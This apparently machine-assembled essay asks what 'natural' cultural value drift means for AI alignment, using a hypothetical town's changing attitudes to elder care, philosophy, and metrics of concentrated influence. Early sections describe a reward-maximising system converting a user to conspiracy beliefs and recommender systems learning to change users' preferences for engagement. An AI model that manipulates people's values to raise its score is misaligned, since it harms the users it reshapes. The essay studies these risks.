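# Dispersed, competing influences as the meaning of "natural" cultural drift

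## What "natural" cultural drift means and why it cannot mean the absence of influence

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with what people value. A value is a fairly lasting view of what matters and how one ought to live, such as the view that people should keep their promises or respect the old. The values that designers try to make a system serve are its alignment target. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, point out that alignment is never finished because nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. Changing values are a second reason to doubt that alignment can be finished. Values in any society shift over the decades, and AI systems may now be among the causes, because millions of people consult large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts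 of text to write replies to whatever a user types.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show what can go wrong when designers ignore this. They model a person's values at a given moment as a reward function, a rule that scores each of the system's actions, and they let those actions change the rule. In one toy case, the system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially scores this action at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each based on his values at the time, will convert him if it plans over at least three steps, because one score of −100 followed by two of +100 gives a positive total.

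Scoring everything by Bob's starting values solves the problem if he starts out free of conspiracy theories. But if he already believed them when the designers measured his values, the same rule rewards the system for keeping him a believer, and for pulling him back if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

A designer who wants neither result needs a baseline, which is a course of value change that the designer considers acceptable and can judge an AI system's influence against. The system serves a target, and the designer uses the baseline to judge which changes in that target are fair. Carroll and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a system influenced a person has to say "relative to what?" Their analysis covers individuals. They think the model would extend to a society's collective preferences, but they leave that to later work.

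For a society, a common answer is that values should change naturally, by cultural drift and without AI steering them. In the everyday sense, cultural drift is gradual change in a population's values that no one planned as a whole. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, the economist Robin Hanson says that people who reach old age find that the culture's deepest values have changed, as well as the houses and gadgets they expected to change. Population geneticists use "drift" more narrowly, for random change in how common a trait is, without selection for or against it. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017) recounts that early writers on culture used the term vaguely, and that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman gave it the geneticists' chance-based sense in 1981. The demand that values change naturally concerns only the everyday sense, because sermons and wages,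 unlike chance copying, push people in definite directions.

### Elder care in one town

In a hypothetical town, people gossip about a daughter who moves her widowed father into a care home. Over the next thirty years, attitudes change without anyone planning it. By the end, most residents think a good home is a sensible choice, and a few think a daughter who gives up her job to nurse a parent is being foolish.

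Many people and institutions still influenced the change. Parents told their grown children that they did not want to be a burden. The old priest preached filial duty, and his successor preached about how tired the carers were. The cannery, the main employer, put women on shifts. A popular television drama showed a cheerful care home. The woman at number twelve told everybody that her mother had started playing cards again after she moved into a care home. Each of these is a source of influence, meaning a person, institution, medium or AI system that changes what people value or believe.

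Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, offer a framework that covers such cases. They propose that preferences respond to the physical and social surroundings, including what most people do and approve of. Preferences also respond to capability, since people on average come to prefer what they find easier to do, and to behaviour itself. For example, a daughter may use the home only because her shifts leave her no choice, and then come to approve of homes because she has used one. Franklin and colleagues call the framework preliminary, and they assembled it from earlier findings in psychology and behavioural science without testing it in a new experiment. Its central claim, that preferences have many outside causes and often change, is modest and hard to dispute.

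Removing any one of these influences would change the town's course. Without the television drama, the town might reach the same attitude ten years later, and without the cannery's shifts it might never reach it. None of these courses has an obvious claim to be the one the town would have followed "by itself". If all the influences were removed, no one would have told a child what children owe their parents, and no neighbour would have set an example to copy or avoid. The residents have no purer attitude to elder care underneath the one they learned, so without any influences they would have none.

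Even if affection for one's parents is inborn and would survive the subtraction, it does not determine what people think of care homes. The residents loved their parents throughout the thirty years, yet they reversed their opinion of care homes in that time because of the other sources.

### Three readings of "natural"

The word was causing trouble long before anyone applied it to AI. John Stuart Mill, in *Nature*, separated two main senses. In the wide sense, nature is everything that happens together with its causes, and then everything artificial is natural as well: a ship floats by the same laws as a fallen tree. On this sense a chatbot's effect on the town would be as natural as the priest's, and the word would sort nothing from anything. In the narrower sense, nature is what takes place "without the agency, or without the voluntary and intentional agency, of man". The "or" in that phrase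 joins two quite different ideas, and both turn up in talk about values. With a third possibility added, the candidates are these:

1. *Uninfluenced.* Values change naturally when nothing outside the person acts on them.
2. *Undirected.* Values change naturally when no one designs the overall result.
3. *Dispersed.* Values change naturally when many sources influence them and those sources check one another.

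As the example of the town shows, "natural" drift cannot mean drift without influence. We can picture a river untouched by human action, but values exist only in people, who acquire them largely from other people. Requiring the absence of influence would therefore rule out every value anyone has held.

There are two ways to rescue it, and both give up the original idea. One is to say that the natural attitude is the one residents would reach on calm reflection, with full information and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues observe that choosing these conditions expresses a preference about preferences. A person might equally believe that her real wishes come out when she is moved or frightened. A resident who trusts calm reflection about her father learned that trust somewhere, quite possibly from the priest.

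The other option is to define natural drift as the change that would happen without AI. Carroll and colleagues formally define "natural reward evolution" as the way a person's values would change if the system did nothing. This definition is coherent, but it removes only one source of influence, so it no longer describes an absence of influence. Anyone who uses it must also explain why the remaining influences should set the standard. If a cannery owned a town's newspaper and paid for its school and church roof, the cannery would largely determine how the town changed without AI.

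The undirected reading has better precedent. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (fifth edition, 1782), Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He warned against crediting legendary founders such as Romulus and Lycurgus with institutions that probably grew out of their peoples' situation and habits. According to the Online Library of Liberty's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*, the same observation led the economist Friedrich Hayek to his idea of spontaneous order. The town fits Ferguson's description well, because its priests, its employer and the scriptwriters all wanted something, but nobody planned the attitude that resulted.

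It is unclear what must be undesigned for cultural drift to count as natural. If no one involved may intend to change anybody's values, then the sermons were unnatural, and so is most of what parents do. Ferguson's claim is more reasonable because it concerns the overall result, but it doesn't account for degrees of design. Suppose the cannery had campaigned for care homes and got most of what it wanted, with television and the neighbours accounting for the rest. A test based only on whether there was an overall plan would have to class that outcome as either designed or undesigned, and neither seems right.

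AI widens the gap. Suppose a company tunes its chatbot to be brief and practical, and brief, practical answers about an ailing father tend to end with a list of care homes. Nobody at the company has an opinion about elder care. Within a few years the town's values have shifted, and those of ten thousand other towns have shifted in the same direction. People caused this change but nobody designed it, so it counts as natural on the undirected reading. Yet it is close to what people fear when they say that values should not change under the influence of AI.

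Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe this possibility in general terms in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. They call AI systems partly invisible cultural forces and warn of a "collective cultural drift" in which populations slowly change their orientation through repeated use of AI without recognising where the change came from. Part of their evidence comes from Glickman and Sharot (2025), who found that small errors of judgement grew into larger biases as people interacted repeatedly with an AI system, and that the participants did not notice its contribution. That study tested individuals, so applying its findings to whole populations is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

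Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to keep users engaged raise a related puzzle. Carroll and colleagues argue that such a system can have an incentive to change what its users want, because the changed users may engage more later. No engineer chose the change in taste, but the software arrived at it by searching for whatever raised the engagement score. Reading "natural" as "undirected" does not settle whether that counts as direction.

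Ferguson hints at what is missing when he writes that men are forever forming schemes, and that anyone who would scheme for others finds an opponent in every person disposed to scheme for himself. In his account, then, there is no overall design in good part because the many designs obstruct one another. He was writing about forms of government, and it would be a stretch to credit him with a theory of how values ought to change, but the point also applies to the town. The old priest could contradict the television drama from the pulpit. A neighbour whose father had been miserable in the home could undo the effect of the cannery's brochure in one conversation.

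In the dispersed reading, "natural" means that influence is dispersed. Influence is dispersed when many independent sources each have a small share of it and others can oppose them. Sources are independent if they would not all err or lean the same way for a shared reason. One source opposes another by contradicting it, exposing it or offering people an alternative, which limits its effect. Influence is concentrated when one source, or a group of sources that move together, has a large share.

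On this reading, the main question about the chatbot is whether influence stays dispersed. Its maker's intentions matter less, and so does the fact that it influences people, since every source does. If residents hear it as one voice among several, and the priest and the woman at number twelve can still talk them out of its advice, its arrival is one more event in the town's ordinary history. If most residents take its word over everyone else's, influence has become concentrated, whether or not anyone planned it. The same happens less visibly if the new priest drafts his sermons with it and the scriptwriters draft their episodes with it, because the town still has five or six sources but they have begun to push in the same direction. Across many towns, this would probably show up as homogenization, a fall in the variety of values, ideas or expression across a population. Guilbeault and colleagues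 add that the most advanced models require capital, computing power and data that a few corporations and states hold, so those few have the power to steer culture.

Research on cultural evolution gives some independent reason to care about each source's share of influence. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that when a few of the people whom others copy have outsized influence, the effective size of the population shrinks, and that in small populations even harmful variants can become common by chance. The argument concerns random copying, which is only part of what happens in a real town, but it suggests that concentrated influence carries a risk even when the dominant source means well.

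One proposal is that "natural" cultural drift is best understood as "dispersed" drift, which has no single author. It is unclear whether people who ask for natural change mean exactly this, and the proposal may work better as a revision of the word's meaning than as a description of how people use it.

### A claim about process

The proposal is about how a population came to hold its values, not whether those values are good. Two residents who disagree bitterly about care homes could still agree on whether the town's view was formed fairly.

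Judging a change by its process is familiar. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, and they argue that people have preferences about how their preferences form. They cite the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, which prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way. That rule combined judgements of process and outcome, since it required harm as well as an objectionable method. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* likewise separates legitimate from illegitimate value change, and it concludes that alignment requires AI systems not to cause illegitimate changes and not to prevent legitimate ones. The second duty counts against freezing the town's values as they were on the day the chatbot arrived.

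A process standard is attractive partly because designers have little basis for judging the content of a cultural change. By their own values, the town's residents of thirty years ago would say its change was not an improvement, while today's residents would say it was. Carroll and colleagues found a version of this problem in the case of Bob. They could keep the mathematics the same and change only the story around it, and influence that had seemed sinister came to seem desirable. The formal structure alone did not settle which Bob should decide. A process standard still depends on values, since a preference for dispersed influence is itself a value that some people hold more strongly than others, but designers can apply it without first settling the argument about care homes.

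Calling a change natural in this sense also doesn't show that its outcome is good. Mill objected to treating "according to nature" as a reason to approve of something, because the whole purpose of human action is to improve on the spontaneous course of things. In a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes, Hanson argues that cultural evolution keeps a society on a good course only while there is enough variety and selection pressure for the speed at which surroundings and culture are changing. Otherwise, culture drifts into habits that serve people badly. The town could have drifted this way, coming to regard its old people as a nuisance through thirty years of sermons, shift rotas and gossip, with no source dominant and every source open to contradiction. Under the dispersed reading, that change would be natural, and a resident who thought it shameful would have to object on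 other grounds.

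## Why many competing influences may be what people value in natural drift

If a town can drift naturally into treating its old people as a nuisance, it is fair to ask why anyone should care whether the drift was natural. One possible answer is that people who ask for natural change mainly want nobody to be in control of it, and that competing influences secure this. Set out as an argument:

1. To control a culture's values, an agent must be able to aim at an outcome for them and to correct departures from it.
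2. Where many sources of influence compete, none of them can do this for the whole culture.
3. Therefore dispersed influence changes people's values without placing the culture under anyone's control.

This argument combines ideas from writers on liberty, constitutions, science and city government, few of whom had cultural drift in mind. It also assumes that people mind control more than influence. A resident who learns that her opinion of care homes came from her mother, her shifts and some gossip probably won't mind. She will probably feel wronged if she learns that the cannery planned the same opinion, surveying the town every spring and adjusting its campaign until she agreed. This is an intuition rather than a finding, and some people may not share it.

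### What control requires

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Wanting the sun to rise is not control, because it would rise anyway, and neither is winning a lottery, because the winner could not do it reliably. On their account, a controller must be able to set and revise goals, and must have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The controller also needs "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to cope with whatever gets in the way. The people and machines that carry out the plan must work toward roughly the same goals.

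Suppose the cannery's owner wants the town to approve of care homes so that more women will take shifts, and he puts a brochure in every pay packet. To control the result, he would have to find out what residents now think, notice that Sunday's sermon undid the brochure's effect, and have something else to try. If he can't do those things, he has influenced the town without controlling the result.

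Correction may not be necessary, though. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis imagined a few "conditioners" who use a perfected psychology to make all later generations what they please. Lewis thought their age would dominate every later one, even though the conditioners could correct nothing after they died. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) raises a similar difficulty with a mathematical model of a social network, in which people influence one another's opinions while an AI system alters what they express. The system's bias stays fixed, so nothing in the model senses or corrects anything, but the bias still shifts the opinions the network settles on.

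A fixed push takes people where somebody wanted only if nothing disturbs it. Lewis accepted that each generation limits its predecessors' power by resisting them, and his conditioners win because they have overcome that resistance in advance. The claim about control therefore holds in any culture where people still resist. But in the network model, one-sided influence can move a population a long way with nobody in control, so a lack of control cannot be the only thing worth wanting.

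The word "able" in the premise also matters. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are dominated when someone has a power to interfere with them that they do not control, so he counts even the slave of a kindly master as dominated. By that standard, a company able to steer the town has power over it even in years when it chooses not to.

### Whether competition keeps anyone from control

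An early defence of the second premise comes from politics. In *The Federalist 51*, which argued for the proposed Constitution of the United States, James Madison (1788) considered two ways to protect a minority from a majority with a common interest. One was to create a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. Madison preferred the other, which was to include so many kinds of citizen that an unjust majority would be unlikely to form. He compared this with religious freedom, which he thought rested on a "multiplicity of sects", and he expected the protection to grow with the number of sects and interests.

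Competing influences make it hard to assemble a coalition. The cannery's owner would need the priest, the scriptwriters and the woman at number twelve, and each of them wants something different. Madison was writing about laws and rights, but his reasoning extends fairly naturally to values, since sects compete to shape what people believe.

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill credited Europe's development to its "plurality of paths". He thought the groups on those paths were intolerant and that each would have liked to force the others onto its own. But their attempts rarely had lasting success, and in time each group accepted some of the good that the others had to offer. This is mutual checking, in which rival sources limit one another's effect. Mill mostly asserted this history rather than demonstrating it. He also contrasted Europe with a China that he believed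 had stood still for thousands of years, a Victorian stereotype that doesn't support his argument.

In *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi addressed a worry about science that someone might also have about culture, that without a controller it would be mere noise. He observed that women shelling peas together achieve only the sum of what each would do alone, as do chess teammates playing separate games. Scientists differ because each takes account of what the others have found, and Polanyi thought science could not progress through isolated efforts.

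He called problems of this kind polycentric and described solving them by "independent mutual adjustments", dealing with one centre at a time while treating the others as fixed. *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), an essay that quotes the passage, illustrates this method with a weight hung from a framework. Each part of the framework adjusts to the stress, and the whole settles into a stable shape, although no part contains a plan of that shape.

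The legal scholar Lon Fuller later applied the idea to law. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied it to metropolitan areas, where dozens of separate authorities run the schools, water and police. They defined a polycentric system as one with many formally independent centres of decision, and treated whether the centres actually acted independently as a question to investigate case by case. Later definitions add that the centres have limited powers and work under shared rules. The rules matter in the town as well. If the cannery can evict anyone who contradicts its brochure, the town nominally has several sources of influence, but they do very little to check one another.

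Polanyi's work makes it believable that order can arise without a director, but it doesn't show that a town's values will settle anywhere good. Scientists share standards for judging a result, whereas the priest and the cannery have no agreed test of what a daughter owes her father.

The second premise also has a problem with scale. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. If ten sects divide a town among themselves and each keeps its members away from everyone else, no sect controls the town, yet every resident is under one sect's control. Each person therefore has to be within reach of several sources of influence, because dispersion across the population is not enough.

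Some theorists would reject the premise because it credits competition with too much. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that an outsider can disturb a social system but never control it. If so, even a monopolist could not control a culture, and competition would have nothing to prevent. Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's alternative, watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, is structurally very close to control. The reply seems right. A state that ran every school and television channel for forty years, and surveyed the results, would not get everything it wanted, but it would get far more than the cannery did. Control comes in degrees, so it is safer to claim that competition keeps control low.

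A harder problem is that many dispersed influences may together act as a controller. Chin and colleagues accept that a loose community can set and achieve goals even if its decisions never pass through a central point. Mill feared something similar from public opinion, which he called the unorganised counterpart of an organised system for making people alike. He noted that custom of this kind permits change "provided all change together". For example, neighbours who watch a daughter, disapprove of her, and watch again to see whether she has changed are sensing and correcting her behaviour, although none of them designed the arrangement.

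One reply is that no neighbour can use this pressure for a purpose of his own. That is true, but it gives the daughter little comfort. A better reply is that influence is dispersed, by definition, only if other sources can oppose each source. If all the gossips push the same way, they act as a group, and influence is concentrated in them. The drawback of this reply is that much of traditional village life no longer counts as natural.

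### Without a controller, but not in control

With those corrections, the conclusion describes a familiar condition. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity as a whole has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people, and it has been resilient because its many parts do not all fail for the same reason.

Lewis argued that Man's power to make himself what he pleases means the power of some men to make other men what *they* please. This is a reason to value competing influences, because values that residents pick up from many rival sources don't serve any one person's plan for them, even if every source had one.

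But people can be free of anyone else's control and still not control their own lives. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without anything else gaining it, because events overwhelm their ability to set and pursue goals. Thirty years of sermons, shifts and gossip could leave the town with an attitude that no resident would have chosen. Mill wanted people to choose their own plan of life. He thought a man who lets "the world, or his own portion of it" choose it for him needs only an ape's talent for imitation. Many competing influences can produce such a man as well as a single influence can. The argument gives people a reason to dislike concentrated influence, but it doesn't show that dispersed influence makes them self-governing.

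### One source or many, honest or manipulative

Nothing so far depends on how the sources do their persuading. Influence is honest, roughly, when it gives people true information, real experience or reasons that they can weigh. It is manipulative when it works by deceiving them or by getting round their judgement. Crossing this distinction with the number of sources gives four versions of the town:

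| | Honest | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **One source** | Everyone consults the same well-informed adviser about care homes. The adviser never lies, but its blind spots become the town's, and nobody is in a position to notice them. | The cannery owns the newspaper and the school, and hides how badly the homes treat people. Residents have nowhere else to find out. |
| **Many sources** | Nurses, priests, former carers and neighbours report what they have seen, and they disagree. Residents can compare the accounts. | Rival care companies, employers and preachers all mislead people for their own ends. They expose some of one another's lies, and residents may stop believing anyone. |

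Even an honest adviser can cause losses when everyone relies on it. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* explores this case through the television series *Pluribus*, in which most of humanity joins a single calm and kindly mind. The mind insists that it cannot lie, but nobody outside it can check. The essay also points out that serving one moral objective is itself a moral commitment, so millions of people who consult the same model take on that commitment without choosing it. A television series is not evidence, but the two losses it illustrates, of independent verification and of moral variety, do not require bad intent.

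One objection to the example of the manipulative crowd is that a thousand manipulators are no better than one. This is true for a particular daughter on a particular day, and she may even be worse off with a thousand, because more people are deceiving her about more things. Anyone who objects to manipulation should object to each manipulator, however many there are.

The advantage of having many manipulators is that their rival interests can make up for what Madison called "the defect of better motives". A care company that lies about its competitor gives the competitor a reason to expose the lie, and neither can count on winning the town over to the attitude it prefers. This advantage disappears when all the manipulators profit from the same falsehood. If every care company gains from the false belief that fathers come to harm at home, competition will not correct the belief and may even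 favour whichever company spreads it best. Dispersion and honesty are therefore separate requirements, and a designer has to secure both.

### Churches, states and broadcasters

Another objection is that the world of many competing influences, used here as a baseline, may have hardly existed. For centuries a single church instructed whole countries, and later a state school system or a couple of broadcasters did. Mill, writing long before television, thought that people of different ranks and trades had come to read, hear and see the same things. He blamed education, better communications, commerce and the rule of public opinion.

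The complaint is a good objection to using an earlier decade as the baseline. Much past change in values would not count as natural under the dispersed reading, so a designer cannot simply ask what would have happened in 1955. The complaint is a weaker objection to dispersion as a standard, because people can reasonably judge both the state church and the chatbot by a condition that neither met.

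Institutions that concentrated influence in the past were also weaker than a list of them suggests. Lewis recalled the schemes of Plato, Elyot and Locke for bringing up children, and remarked that such planners had achieved very little because real mothers, nurses and children were obstinate. A church could get people to attend without knowing what they said at home afterwards. This weakens the historical complaint, but it also raises a problem for defenders of dispersion. Influence may have stayed dispersed partly because nobody knew how to concentrate it, and a better technique could remove that protection without any change in the law.

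### The single wise source

A single source of influence could perhaps be better than many competing ones. *DeliberationBench* (2026) judges language models' influence on users' views by comparing it with that of a deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens studies and discusses a question before giving an opinion. The paper concedes that a model's influence might sometimes be better than the poll's, for instance where the model supplies information that moves people in the opposite direction from the poll. Penalising a model for that would be wrong, so the paper proposes investigating large differences one at a time, with particular suspicion of those that benefit the model's maker.

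On a given question, one well-informed source may be more accurate than a town whose residents disagree, and many competing sources can leave a town wrong for decades. The argument about control does not rule this out.

A single dominant influence raises the question of how people would know whether it was wise. Madison called a will independent of society "but a precarious security" because it may take up the majority's unjust views as readily as the minority's rightful interests. The problem is worse with values. Patients who stay ill will sooner or later show that advice about medicines was bad, but a source that shapes people's values also shapes the standards by which they judge it. Lewis made this point about his conditioners, who could not use "good" as a guide because they were deciding what the word would mean for everyone. The townspeople are relying on luck unless they have some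 other source by which to judge whether their adviser is wise.

Mill thought that everything wise or noble begins with individuals, and that the public does well to follow them knowingly. But he held that such people can claim only the freedom to point out the way, because the power to compel others would corrupt them and stunt everyone else.

Chin and colleagues give the example of Christianity in third-century Rome. Following the sociologist Rodney Stark (1996), they attribute its growth partly to a plague during which Christians nursed the sick while others abandoned them. Christians were a minority with no power to compel anyone, but they gained a large following because people could see that their practice saved lives.

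If "natural" drift means drift under dispersed influences, then a source that keeps persuading people honestly will end up with a large share of influence and count as a case of concentration. A defender of this definition can object even to influence that a source has earned, which seems harsh, or accept a large share as long as rivals can still challenge it. The second option seems more sensible, but it makes the size of the share matter less than the original definition implied, and it makes dispersion harder to measure.

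### AI as one more cultural technology

All of this may overstate AI's importance. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are not intelligent agents and should be compared with print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. A market price condenses many facts about who wants what into one usable number, losing most of the detail. A large model does something similar for written and visual culture. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

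If they are right, the town's chatbot is mostly a digest of many old voices rather than a new one, and it might widen a lonely resident's range of influences. Farrell and colleagues also warn that a model is most accurate about whatever was common in its training data, which could make culture more uniform, and that the models have only a few owners. As a remedy, they suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another. People worked over a long time to develop the editing, peer review, libel law and election law that tempered the effects of earlier technologies.

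Their comparison shows that concentrated cultural influence is an old problem with some old remedies. It also shifts attention from the model to its owner, since a digest has no aims and so cannot be a controller. But the sources in a digest no longer check one another. The priest and the woman at number twelve may both have contributed to the training text, and neither is there to object when the model summarizes it.

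Later work has also moved away from treating AI as a digest. Guilbeault and colleagues, including Farrell's co-author, the sociologist James Evans, now describe AI as a distinct cultural and evolutionary force, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly treats it as an active participant in culture. Guilbeault and colleagues follow Brinkmann and colleagues (2023), who argue that machines are changing how cultural variants arise, how they spread and which ones last. Their standard example is the 37th move AlphaGo made in a well-known game of Go. AlphaGo had found the move by playing against itself, and put the chance of a human playing it at one in ten thousand. Human play became more inventive afterwards. However, winning provides a test of new ways of playing Go, and there is no comparable test of whether a town's new attitude to its old people is an improvement.

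If anything about chatbots differs in kind from earlier influences, it is more likely to be their conversations. When the television drama showed a cheerful care home, its writers had little idea how any particular viewer took it. Everyone saw the same episode, so the priest could answer it on Sunday. A chatbot learns what a daughter is worried about, replies to that worry, and may take up the subject again the next day. It can sense, intervene and vary its responses in ways that past persuaders could not, and it can do so with millions of people at once. The priest does not hear these conversations, so he cannot contradict what the chatbot says in them.

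The nearest precedent for the chatbot is probably the confessional. One church held private conversations in every parish, but through thousands of priests, each with his own judgement and a duty not to pass on what he had heard. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) points out that with a chatbot, one firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and revises the rules alone. Users cannot take their history with the system to a rival, which makes it harder to leave.

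Private conversations with AI may also displace other sources of influence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes two possible outcomes if AI companions make up more of people's relationships and other humans influence them less. A society's values might freeze because there is less social pressure to change norms. Or agreeable companions might encourage each user in beliefs and tastes that nobody else can tolerate, so people might not become alike even if they all used the same model. The paper suggests these two effects are unlikely to cancel out.

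None of this amounts to control as Chin and colleagues define it. To steer the town, someone would have to set a goal for it, gather what the separate conversations reveal, and adjust the model until the town's attitudes moved. Competing firms make that harder, although *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that three commercial models shifted users' values in the same direction, so several models will not necessarily check one another. Still, one firm could have the means to do all three things, which no cannery or broadcaster ever had. On Pettit's view of domination, that capacity is already objectionable if nobody outside the firm can check it. For those who care only about control that someone exercises, the comparison with print and markets holds until the firm uses that capacity.

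## How to measure each source's share of influence

To tell whether influence over a town is concentrated, we need to measure how much of it each source has. Economists have worked on similar problems for decades, because regulators want to know when one company has too much of a market or of the news. Summarising a list of shares is fairly easy, but deciding what the shares should measure is harder.

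### Summarising a list of shares

Suppose residents get everything they hear about elder care from four sources. A television channel takes up 60 per cent of their attention, the church 20 per cent, and a newspaper and a telephone helpline 10 per cent each. The usual summary is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

The index is 1 if a single source has all the attention, and it approaches zero as attention spreads over more sources. Competition authorities usually square percentages instead, which gives 4,200 on a scale that ends at 10,000. The index is also the probability that two randomly chosen minutes of the town's attention went to the same source, in this case 42 per cent.

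Dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of about 2.4, which is how many equally large sources would produce the same index. The town has four sources, but its attention is about as concentrated as if it had 2.4 equal ones.

Another effective number uses entropy, the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the sum of each share multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the minus sign dropped. Here it is 1.09, and raising *e* to that power gives an effective number of about 3.0.

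The two numbers differ because they use different averages of the same four shares. Both averages weight each source by its share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the ordinary average, 0.42. The Shannon version uses the geometric average, about 0.337, and dividing 1 by that gives 3.0. Small values lower a geometric average more than an ordinary one, so small sources raise the Shannon number more.

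The gap grows when there are many small sources. If twenty newsletters with 1 per cent each replaced the newspaper and the helpline, the inverse index would rise only from 2.4 to 2.5, while the Shannon number would rise from 3.0 to 4.7. The inverse index is probably better for someone who fears that one source will dominate, since many small newsletters do little to weaken a channel with 60 per cent, but the Shannon number is more useful if the worry is that minor voices will disappear.

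Neither number shows how large the largest source is. An index of 0.42 implies only that the largest share is between 0.42 and its square root, 0.65. The index is 0.25 when one source has half of all attention and thousands of tiny sources share the rest, but it is also 0.25 when four sources have equal shares. Most people who worry about concentration would find the first case much more alarming, so it makes sense to report the largest share as well.

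### Divided audiences

Adding up attention across a whole population can hide how little choice each person has. Suppose half of a town listens only to source A and the other half only to source B. Each source has 50 per cent of the total, the index is 0.5 and the effective number is 2. All of these figures would be the same in a town where everyone divides their time equally between A and B, even though each resident there has two sources instead of one.

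The Shannon number can separate the two cases. The effective number of sources for a typical resident is *e* raised to the average entropy of residents' individual mixes of sources. Dividing the town's effective number by this figure gives a measure of how much residents differ from one another in the sources they use. With the typical resident's number written first, the town's effective number is 1 × 2 for the divided town and 2 × 1 for the other.

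The difference affects how well the sources can check each other. In the second town, if A starts falsely claiming that care homes drug their residents, B can expose the lie to everyone. In the first town, the people who heard the lie never listen to B, so they will learn the truth only if a neighbour passes it on. The town split among ten closed sects has the same problem, with more groups.

A useful measure therefore has to begin with individual people and find out what each of them listens to.

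### Prat's media power index

The economist Andrea Prat has built such a measure for news. His essay *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2020) describes an earlier attempt that failed, the Diversity Index, which the US Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2003 and a federal appeals court struck down. The index gave television 33.8 per cent of the weight, newspapers 28.8, radio 24.9 and the internet 12.5. It then split each medium's weight equally among the outlets in a local market, so in New York City *The New York Times* counted for no more than the *Staten Island Advance*. It also did not account for whether an outlet's audience had other sources.

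Prat's alternative starts from a source's attention share, which is the fraction of each person's attention that the source receives, averaged over the population. A source has all the attention of a person who follows nothing else, and a quarter of the attention of a person who follows four sources. *Where do people get their news?*, by Kennedy and Prat, illustrates this with an imaginary country whose voters fall into three equal groups. One group watches only TV1, another watches TV2 and reads a newspaper, and the third follows a second newspaper and two websites. Every source reaches a third of the voters, so audience figures would be the same for all of them.

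| Source | Reach | Attention share | Power index |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV1, whose viewers follow nothing else | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| TV2 and the first newspaper, each | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| The second newspaper and the two websites, each | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/8 |

The last column converts each source's attention share into a measure of its power over elections. Prat (2018), in *Media Power*, defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make people vote differently than they would under unbiased reporting. Suppose candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote under unbiased reporting, and a source with attention share *a* campaigns for candidate A. In a bad case, the source wins over a fraction *a* of B's voters and leaves B with (1 − *a*)*s*. The source can just force a tie when (1 − *a*)*s* = 1/2. The power index is the lead B loses in that tie, 2*s* − 1, which equals *a*/(1 − *a*). TV1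 has an attention share of a third, so it could force a tie against a candidate who would otherwise have won by 75 to 25.

This calculation assumes that all voters are naive, meaning they never correct for bias in the news. It also assumes that nobody abandons the biased source and no rival outlet responds. If only a fraction *v* of voters are naive and the rest are immune, *va* replaces *a* in the formula. TV1 could then erase a ten-point lead if about 27 per cent of voters were naive, while TV2, with half the attention share, would need about 55 per cent.

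Prat makes such pessimistic assumptions because researchers know little about how voters combine what they hear from several outlets or how often they notice bias. He therefore looks for an upper bound on what an unscrupulous owner could achieve. His full model also varies how many news items voters remember. Voters who remember only one may get it from the biased source or from another, while those who remember many go with the majority, so a source that changes which side has the majority can win over a whole group of them. For each group, Prat assumes whichever kind of memory helps the manipulator more. The simple formula *a*/(1 − *a*) covers the case in which everyone remembers a single item. In a 2015 draft of *Media Power*, Prat found that for American media the fully pessimistic index was roughly twice as large, although the ranking of companies hardly changed.

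That draft used a telephone survey from 2012. On the simple formula, News Corp, the owner of Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, could have overturned a lead of 22 percentage points, Comcast 15 and Time Warner 12. Almost every American presidential election has been closer than 22 points, but these figures are upper limits, and the true effects could be close to zero. Prat also tried a version based on an earlier estimate of how Fox News's arrival in some towns had changed their votes. That version treated 91 per cent of voters as immune and gave News Corp a 9 per cent chance of swinging a presidential election.

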